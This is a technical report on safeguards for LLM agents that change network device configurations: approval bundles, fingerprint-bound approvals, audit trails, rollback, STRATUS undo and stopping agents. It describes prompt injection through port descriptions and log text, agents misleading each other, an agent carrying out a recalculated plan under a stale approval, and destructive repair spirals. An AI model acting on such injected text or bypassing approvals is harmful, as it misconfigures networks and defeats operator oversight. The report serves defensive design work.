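At the planner-executor level, a person often stands between the proposal and the commit. Asking that person to read the agent's conversation would take a long time and would mix facts with the agent's interpretation. Bilal and colleagues propose a fixed bundle instead, which holds the diff, the conditions that must be true beforehand, the results of the checks, the rollout plan, the rollback triggers and links to the evidence. For one camera, the first screen might look like this:

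```
Change chg_91d4 on sw7            approval expires 14:30

  Ethernet1/3  access VLAN   20 -> 120

Predicted effect
  Ethernet1/3 can reach the recorder     no -> yes
  Ethernet1/3 can reach VLAN 20          yes -> no

Not checked
  Whether the device on Ethernet1/3 is a camera
```

The predicted effect should come from a verifier, because reviewers can easily miss it. In the earlier OSPF example, few would have guessed from the one changed link cost that traffic would bypass the firewall. The "not checked" line shows the reviewer what only a person can find out.

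Cui and colleagues would add a reason for the recommendation, a forecast of what happens if nobody acts and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The forecast is useful because refusing a change can also do harm. The score deserves less trust, and Cui and colleagues themselves consider confidence scores insufficient. A model may give just as high a score when it has misunderstood the request.

The framework runs software checks before human review, so reviewers do not spend time on invalid proposals. The reviewer can then approve, reject, modify or defer the change. If the reviewer modifies it, the framework does not run the checks again. A reviewer can mistype an address, so the harness should treat an edited change as a new proposal.

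### Tying the approval to the change

An approval is of little use if the change can differ from what the reviewer saw. *Agent Infrastructure Control Protocol* (Paxton, 2026) describes AICP, a protocol for infrastructure in general, in which reviewers approve a plan with a revision number and an expiry time. Each approval names the person who gave it and applies only to one exact revision, with its list of changes. If anything relevant changes, the plan gets a new revision and the old approval does not carry over. The system must also check permissions again immediately before it acts, in case somebody has revoked them or declared an emergency stop.

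For the camera, the harness would store a fingerprint of the approved diff and of the configuration it was based on. Suppose a reviewer approves the change at 14:00, and at 14:10 an engineer moves Ethernet1/3 to VLAN 30 for a door controller. The diff is now "30 -> 120", which doesn't match the stored fingerprint, so the harness refuses to commit and someone has to review the port again.

A diff can also stay the same while its effect changes. If the engineer had instead given VLAN 120 to the guest Wi-Fi, the diff would still be "20 -> 120", but the camera would end up on the guest network. The fingerprint must therefore include the settings the predicted effect depended on, such as what VLAN 120 is used for. As with transaction identifiers, it should not cover the whole switch, or unrelated edits would cancel the approval.

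Paxton forbids a system from recalculating an outdated plan and carrying out the new version under the old approval. An agent might do this because it treats the new version as the same task. Paxton also rejects approval of a prose summary alone and does not let a client claim that it has approval. In a harness, the reviewer's decision should therefore arrive through a separate login that the agent cannot use, never as text in the agent's conversation.

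Neither proposal is a standard. The draft by Cui and colleagues, written at Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, is an informational contribution to a research group. It expires on 2 January 2027. Paxton alone wrote AICP, and published its first version on 2 September 2026. That version expires on 6 March 2027. AICP would need a separate profile to define the settings and actions of network devices. An operator can adopt the approval rules without either document, since the rules need only a database and a hash function.

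### When the reviewer stops looking

People who approve many similar requests may begin to approve them by habit. Cui and colleagues list this tendency to trust automated advice, called automation bias, among their open questions. There is little evidence on it. None of the 28 language model evaluations in the survey by Bilal and colleagues was mainly a long-term study of how people work with these systems, so it is unknown how many faulty changes a tired reviewer would catch.

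The problem is likely to be serious. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes a day and 15 are faulty, about the rate of the best setting in NetConfArena. Suppose also that the gates stop nine in ten faulty changes and no sound ones (again an invented figure). The reviewer then receives an average of 86.5 changes a day, of which 1.5 are faulty, or one in 58. At five minutes each, the reviews would take more than seven hours. Better gates make attentive review even harder, because the remaining faults are rarer and are ones the software failed to detect.

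The most direct remedy is to send reviewers fewer changes. Bilal and colleagues suggest a risk score that adds up how much of the network a change could affect, how unfamiliar the change is and how poorly the tests cover it. A fixed policy could approve low-scoring changes, such as moving one unused port to a camera VLAN, and leave the reviewer with perhaps ten a day. Paxton has a similar fast path for routine work, which must still pass every policy check.

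An operator can test whether reviewers are paying attention by having the harness occasionally show them a change with a known fault, which it will never commit, and record whether they reject it. If a reviewer approves half of these faulty changes, approval is adding much less safety than the operator assumes. Approvals that take three seconds are another warning sign. For changes that could cut off a whole site, a second reviewer helps only if both reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers.

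### Misleading text from devices

Much of what an agent reads from a network is free text, such as port descriptions, the names devices announce to their neighbours, and log entries that repeat strings sent by users or remote systems. A language model receives this text in the same context as the operator's request and may not distinguish the two. If text from a device resembles an instruction, the agent may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

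Even text that is not malicious can mislead an agent. A port's description might still read "unused, free to reassign" three years after somebody connected an alarm system to it. An engineer would probably check whether the port was active, but an agent may take the description as fact.

Bilal and colleagues sort sources into authoritative, advisory and untrusted, and class log text that users can influence as untrusted. An agent may use untrusted text to decide what to investigate, but must not make a write based on it without an independent check. Cui and colleagues recommend keeping retrieved text separate from instructions, labelling its source and cleaning it before the model reads it. These measures reduce the risk, but no filter can recognise every misleading sentence, particularly one that was true when it was written.

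An operator should therefore set permissions on the assumption that the agent will sometimes be misled. NACM's rules do not depend on descriptions or the agent's reasoning, so NACM denies a route change from the port agent however convincing the text was. A misled agent can still do harm within its permissions. With a limit of five ports an hour and no human approval, it could move 40 ports to the wrong VLAN during an eight-hour night. An operator who cannot accept that many misconfigured ports needs a lower limit.

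Approval has to work even when the agent has been misled. If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, a misleading description can deceive both the agent and the reviewer. The screen should show the diff and the verifier's results separately from anything the agent wrote. Agents can mislead each other in the same way, so permission to edit port descriptions is riskier than it appears if other agents read them.

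NACM also counts the writes a device has refused since it last restarted. A sudden rise in this count can prompt an engineer to find out whether an agent is making mistakes, acting on misleading input or missing a permission it needs.

### What to record

When a camera goes offline three weeks after a change, an engineer needs to find out whether the agent, the reviewer, a gate or the device was at fault. Cui and colleagues ask for the time, the agent, the reviewer's decision, the type of operation, its risk level and the final command, together with the information the agent worked from. Paxton adds links from each step to the one before it. For a network device, a complete record would contain:

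- the operator's request in its original words, and who made it;
- the agent's identity, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools and its reasoning setting;
- what the agent read, from which device and at what time;
- the exact diff and the fingerprint of the configuration it was based on;
- the result of every check, including those on versions that failed;
- who approved the change, what the screen showed and when the approval expired;
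- the commands sent to the device and its replies;
- the times of the commit and of its confirmation or reversal;
- the expected effects and, separately, the effects that somebody or something measured;
- the earlier configuration, or a reference that can restore it.

The separation between expected and measured effects comes from Paxton, who forbids copying the plan into the result. Without this rule, the camera's connection to the recorder could be recorded as working when nobody had tested it. The record also needs an "unknown" value for commits during which the harness lost contact.

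The record should include the agent's explanation for a change, labelled as the agent's own statement. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. A list of what the agent read before the change is more useful, because an engineer can check it for stale descriptions or old measurements.

The harness should write the record as events happen and store it where the agent cannot edit it. Configurations often contain passwords and keys, so the harness has to remove these from the record or restrict who can read them. An engineer should also periodically compare the record with the device's log. If the log contains a commit under the agent's username that is missing from the record, a person or program has used the agent's login without going through the harness.

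## Recovering from a faulty change

Once a client confirms a commit, the device no longer undoes it automatically. If a fault appears later, somebody has to notice it, stop further writes, find out what the devices are running, choose a remedy, apply it and check that service has returned.

### Stopping other writes first

Applying the fix can be one of the shorter steps in a recovery. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a fault in the company's cloud networking services that began at 20:30 UTC on 30 September 2026. Monitoring detected it after 13 minutes, and engineers paused further updates to the gateways at 21:45. They began the rollback at 01:15, once they understood the cause, and customer impact ended an hour later, at 02:15, nearly six hours after the fault began.

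A harness can pause writes as soon as an alarm follows a recent change. If the alarm is false, the pause only delays some routine work. The pause should cover other agents and scheduled scripts, which could spread the fault or overwrite evidence, but leave engineers free to act. During the outage described in CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, Microsoft blocked further configuration changes to keep the faulty state from spreading, and deployed its "last known good" configuration in phases.

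Recovery also requires restarting whatever was paused during the fault. In January 2023, a command meant to change the address of one Microsoft router made every router in the company's wide area network recalculate its routes. According to ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage*, most services had recovered by 09:00 UTC. But the systems that remove unhealthy devices and balance traffic had paused during the fault, and some paths lost packets from 09:35 until engineers restarted those systems by hand. Full recovery took until 12:43. The harness should list everything it pauses and keep the incident open until all of it is running again.

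### When the reply to a commit is lost

If an agent calls `commit_change` and the connection breaks before an answer arrives, the change may have taken effect, may have failed to reach the device, or may still be in progress. The server's record of completed commits normally shows what happened, but the server may have crashed after sending the commit and before recording the result. In that case, the harness has to read the device's state before anyone tries again.

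The harness should open a new session, lock the configuration and only then read the settings that the change was meant to alter. Without the lock, a delayed request from the old session could take effect just after the read. If the old session still holds the lock, the harness has to end that session first, which also reverses any unconfirmed commit that has no persist token.

| What the harness reads | Likely explanation | Next step |
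|---|---|---|
| The proposed values | The commit succeeded and the reply was lost | Run the tests, without sending the change again |
| The earlier values | The commit never arrived, or the device undid it | Check the device's log, then propose the change again if it is still needed |
| Other values | Somebody else changed them, or only part of the change took effect | Stop and call an engineer |
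| Nothing, because the device does not answer | Unknown | Record the state as unknown and try another path to the device |

An undo command can be especially dangerous to repeat. Junos numbers its earlier configurations by age, so `rollback 1` loads the previous one. After the agent commits the restored configuration, the faulty one becomes number 1. If the agent misses the reply and sends the same commands again, it brings the fault back. The harness should identify the configuration to restore by a fingerprint, not by its number.

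*Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft by staff of Huawei, Cisco and Telefónica, requires an agent to check that its network state and configuration data are fresh. If the reply to a commit is lost, the agent's context still describes the device as it was before the commit, so the harness should add a new reading of the device to the context and label the old one as out of date.

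### Three remedies for one fault

At 10:00, an agent moves ports Ethernet1/3 and Ethernet1/4 of switch sw7 from VLAN 20 to VLAN 120, because the operator's list describes both as camera ports. The tests pass and the harness confirms the change. At 11:30, an engineer enables Ethernet1/8 for a new door controller. At 13:00, a shop reports that its payment terminal has been offline all morning. The terminal is on Ethernet1/4, which the list wrongly describes as a camera port.

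The harness could restore the configuration saved before 10:00, apply the reverse of the agent's diff, or make a new change that corrects only the mistake:

| Port | Before 10:00 | At 13:00 | After a full restore | After the reverse diff | After a corrective change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet1/3, a camera | VLAN 20 | VLAN 120 | VLAN 20 | VLAN 20 | VLAN 120 |
| Ethernet1/4, the terminal | VLAN 20 | VLAN 120 | VLAN 20 | VLAN 20 | VLAN 20 |
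| Ethernet1/8, the door controller | Off | On | Off | On | On |

The full restore, the reverse diff and the corrective change all bring the terminal back, but the full restore also deletes the engineer's valid edit and cuts off the door controller. The reverse diff keeps that edit but also undoes the camera's move. The corrective change gives the best result, but it requires knowing which port was wrong, while the reverse diff requires only knowing which change caused the fault. During an outage, it is usually better to apply the reverse diff first and redo the camera's move later as a new change.

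A full restore is better when nobody knows which of several changes caused the fault, or when someone has made unrecorded changes. The harness should first compare the saved configuration with the running one, so that an engineer can see which later edits the restore would remove and reapply the valid ones afterwards.

Reverse diffs can fail as well. If the engineer had moved Ethernet1/4 to VLAN 40 at noon, the harness would no longer find the value it was supposed to reverse, and it should stop instead of overwriting the engineer's choice. Conflicts are harder to handle when a later edit depends on the agent's change without touching the same lines. If the agent had also created VLAN 120 and the engineer had since put another port in it, deleting the VLAN would cut off that port. A verifier could predict this, and the device might reject the deletion. The harness should reverse multiple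 changes from newest to oldest, since later changes may rely on earlier ones.

The harness cannot build a reverse diff from the agent's commands alone. A command that deletes an access list does not contain the deleted rules, so the harness has to save them and their positions beforehand. Positions matter because routers read an access list from the top and stop at the first match, so a rule that blocks one address has no effect if the harness restores it below a rule that permits everyone. The saved copy must also include the real passwords and keys that the audit record leaves out, so it needs stricter access limits than the audit record.

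Even an exact restore can cause a fault, because the rest of the network may have changed. Suppose an agent raised a port's MTU from 1400 to 1500, and an engineer later raised the neighbour's to match. Restoring only the agent's port to 1400 would make the two MTUs differ again, which can stop OSPF. A rollback should therefore pass the same checks as any other change and begin as a confirmed commit. The reviewer can approve the reverse diff together with the original change, so that a rollback doesn't have to wait for approval. This approval should apply only if nobody has since changed the settings the reverse diff depends on.

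### What a rollback does not bring back

Restoring a configuration determines how a device behaves from then on, but it does not undo what happened while the faulty one was active. If an agent deletes the settings of a service that assigns addresses, the device may also discard its list of addresses in use. After the rollback, it could give two machines the same address. A private key stored only on the device is also permanently lost if a command erases it.

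Connections that broke during the fault stay broken until someone reopens them, and an interrupted file transfer may have to start again. Routes also take time to return, because when a BGP session ends, each router discards the routes it learned from the other and the two have to exchange them again. Some networks also ignore a route for up to an hour if it has appeared and disappeared several times. An agent that repeatedly applies and reverses a change could therefore prolong the outage, even if every reversal restores the configuration exactly.

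The largest delay may come from all the devices reconnecting at once. If 60,000 home routers lose their connection and the login server can handle 50 a second, the last one gets through after 20 minutes. If each router gives up after 30 seconds and starts again, the server also wastes capacity on abandoned requests. Letting the routers back in groups of 1,500 avoids this waste, because the server can finish each group within 30 seconds.

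This delay made up most of AT&T's nationwide wireless outage on 22 February 2024, according to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator. At 2:42 in the morning, an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the network without the peer review that company procedures required. Three minutes later, the network went into a protective mode and disconnected every device.

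| Time (Central) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:42 | The misconfigured equipment goes live |
| 2:45 | The outage begins |
| About 4:45 | The rollback is complete |
| 5:00 | The infrastructure for emergency services is working again |
| 12:30 | Device registrations return to normal, but some calls still fail |
| After 14:45 | Full service returns |

The rollback took close to two hours, but restoring full service took more than twelve. When the network came back, devices tried to register simultaneously and overwhelmed the registration systems. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to emergency services. A person made the error, but the FCC also blames inadequate testing and missing controls in neighbouring equipment.

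An agent that tested the network at 5:30 and found devices that could not register might decide that the rollback had failed and start changing something else. The harness should give the agent an estimate of how long reconnection takes and block further repairs until that time has passed, unless the figures get worse. The harness should also test the service itself. If it only counted registered devices, it would have closed the incident at 12:30, while calls were still failing.

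### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

AT&T's fault appeared within minutes of the change, but Microsoft had to reverse a change that had run worldwide for more than three months. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* summarises Microsoft's preliminary report, which traces the outage to a defect in a July software update for the gateway servers in front of many Microsoft 365 services. Two later events exposed the defect. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also served email, and nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was offline for an unrelated reason. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the others, and more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours.

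The defect came from an old change to the connection-handling code, not from the more obvious recent change, which was the routine move of Teams to that gateway. An agent told to "undo the last change" might have removed some load and left the defect in place. Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse such an old change, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. Servers that came back too early failed again under the waiting traffic.

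Accounts of the outage's length differ, partly because they measure different things. Microsoft's figures show active impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) gives nearly 20 hours, and Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* gives more than 24. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 4:15 on 14 November, almost 36 hours after the impact began. By any of these counts, recovery continued long after the first reversal. Microsoft applied that reversal to part of the capacity at 7:20 on 13 November, nearly nine hours before the active impact ended.

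Microsoft says the outage involved neither a cyberattack nor AI tools. It concerned server software, not router settings, but a configuration change can also contain a fault that stays hidden until traffic changes. Operators should therefore keep reverse diffs for months, and expect to need a corrective change instead of a revert when too many later edits depend on the faulty one.

### Whether the agent should repair its own error

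The agent that made a change knows what it tried to do and can react within seconds. The agent in the RIP example repaired its own mistake. But the misunderstanding that caused an error may still be in the agent's context. If the agent believes that Ethernet1/4 belongs to a camera, it may explain the offline terminal as a camera fault and change more settings. GPT-5's destructive spirals in NetAgentBench suggest that an agent that keeps trying can do further damage.

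Ordinary code can reverse a known diff, because this requires no judgement about the cause. Judgement is needed to find the cause and design a better change, and an agent with read access can help with both. A new agent with a fresh context is less likely to repeat the reasoning of the agent that made the faulty change, though the two may still share a misconception if they are built on the same model. The new agent should get the operator's request and the measurements before it sees the first agent's explanation.

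### Undo and retry in STRATUS

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a system that divides the work in a similar way. The system repairs faults in cloud services that run on Kubernetes. One agent detects a fault, a second diagnoses it, and a third plans and carries out a repair. The first two have read-only access. A fourth component, the undo agent, reverses failed repairs without making any decisions of its own.

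Its safety rule is called transactional no-regression. STRATUS gives each state of the system a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. A repair then goes through these steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs at most 20 commands, while no other agent may write.
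3. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stays.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty software image, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Severity may also rise temporarily during a successful repair, as in an upgrade that goes from 15 to 22 before ending at 11. Since every repair either ends no worse than it began or the undo agent reverses it, severity between repairs never exceeds its starting level.

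To make changes reversible, STRATUS saves each object's state on a stack before changing it. The undo agent restores the saved states, newest first. STRATUS rejects an action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, all using GPT-4o:

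| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to nine retries, with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 s | $0.88 |
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 s | $0.93 |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first removed the effects of the failed attempt. Thirteen problems and one old model are too few for precise rates, but the difference between nine and three is large enough to take seriously. The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight it relied on a restart of the affected software to clear the injected fault, and a restart would not clear a wrong setting saved on a router.

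The guarantee also depends on exact undo, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve, and on no other agent writing at the same time. It implicitly assumes that the fault does not get worse by itself, but the fault at Microsoft did. On a router, each repair attempt also needs a confirmed commit, in case it cuts off the path to the device.

The score can also hide harm. With all weights set to one, a repair that clears three alerts but breaks one customer's service guarantee lowers severity by two, so STRATUS keeps it. A network harness should reject that repair as a regression. As written, the rule also keeps repairs that have no effect, so useless settings could accumulate. Keeping only repairs that measurably help would be safer for a live network.

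Later work takes a similar approach but adds little evidence about networks. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design for cloud services in which agents can propose repairs only through seven typed actions. A small trusted program checks each proposal and explains any rejection, and the agent has up to three attempts to produce a valid one. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) treats STRATUS's rule as a form of rollback and finds that the evidence for such practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. Bracciale and colleagues injected faults in their pilot on network interfaces, but with a sample of only four.

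### Reaching a device that the change cut off

These remedies work only if the harness can reach the device. Out-of-band access is usually a serial connection to the device's console port through a small server with its own link, such as a mobile connection. Some operators build a complete second network for management.

The second path must not have hidden dependencies on the first. In September 2020, a faulty update took down Microsoft's login service, Azure AD. ZDNET's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that the automated rollback failed because the deployment system's own data was corrupt, so engineers had to bypass that system. Many customers also could not read Microsoft's updates about the outage, because the administration pages required the failed login service. A console server has the same weakness if it checks passwords with a server on the broken network. An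 operator can find such dependencies by periodically disconnecting the normal path to a test device and restoring its configuration through the console.

Serial lines are also slow. At 9,600 bits per second, a console carries about 960 characters a second, so a configuration of 150,000 characters takes more than two and a half minutes to send. Keeping the last good configuration on the device avoids the transfer, and a reverse diff of a few lines takes less than a second to send.

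An agent should not normally have console access, because a console login bypasses NACM and often the typed tools and the verifier as well. If the operator wants automatic recovery, ordinary code can use the console only to restore one stored configuration. Before any change that could affect management access, the harness should test the console login and refuse to commit the change if the login fails.

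### When to stop the agent

STRATUS's nine retries would be too many for most networks, because each one may interrupt traffic again. The time available gives a better limit:

attempts ≤ (acceptable outage − time for a person to take over) ÷ time per attempt

Suppose the operator can accept an outage of 30 minutes, an engineer needs 15 minutes to take over, and each attempt takes six minutes, including its reversal and the time for routes to settle. That leaves time for two attempts. The harness can call the engineer when the first attempt fails, so that the second runs while the engineer prepares. The harness should stop at once if an attempt makes the fault worse, if a reversal fails, or if it can no longer determine the device's state.

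Stopping an agent safely is harder than ending its process. Wu (2026) points out in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* that ending the process saves no state, leaves no trace and cannot be limited to one kind of action. It could also interrupt a change to three switches after only the first has been changed. According to Wu, most existing controls either let an agent run or stop it completely.

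According to Ma and colleagues, a supervisor must be able to pause an agent and keep its state, or stop it permanently, with or without an immediate rollback. Both must work even if the model is stuck in a loop or does not respond, so sending the agent a message asking it to stop is not enough. The harness can do this by withdrawing the write tools. It should then finish or reverse any change in progress, according to rules set in advance, and leave the timers on the devices running.

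Their draft also calls for rollback at three levels: one step, a whole task, or every task in the same conversation. Rolling back every task could undo a long troubleshooting session that started from a wrong assumption. It is also the most likely to conflict with other people's edits, and the draft doesn't specify how to do it. A harness could apply the reverse diffs one at a time, newest first, and stop at the first conflict.

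When an agent hands a problem to a person, Ma and colleagues require the framework to preserve its context and reasoning. An engineer in the middle of an outage needs something shorter first. For the payment terminal, it could look like this:

```
Incident on sw7              agent read-only since 13:02

Fault        Terminal on Ethernet1/4 offline since 10:00
Suspected    chg_91e0 moved the port to VLAN 120 at 10:00
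Tried        Reverse of chg_91e0 at 13:04; reply lost
Device now   Ethernet1/4 still in VLAN 120 (read at 13:06)
Pending      No timers or locks
Blocked      All agent and script writes to sw7
Later edits  Ethernet1/8 enabled by an engineer at 11:30
```

Every line except the suspected cause comes from the harness or the device. The last line is a warning not to restore the whole configuration. Once the terminal works again, the engineer can give the agent the missing fact about Ethernet1/4 and let it continue. The draft lists this as one way to correct an agent. The operator's list of camera ports also needs correcting, or another agent could make the same change.

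Both drafts are individual proposals from July 2026 that expire in January 2027. They describe what operators should be able to do but do not define a protocol for it, so for now each harness needs its own stop and handover mechanisms.
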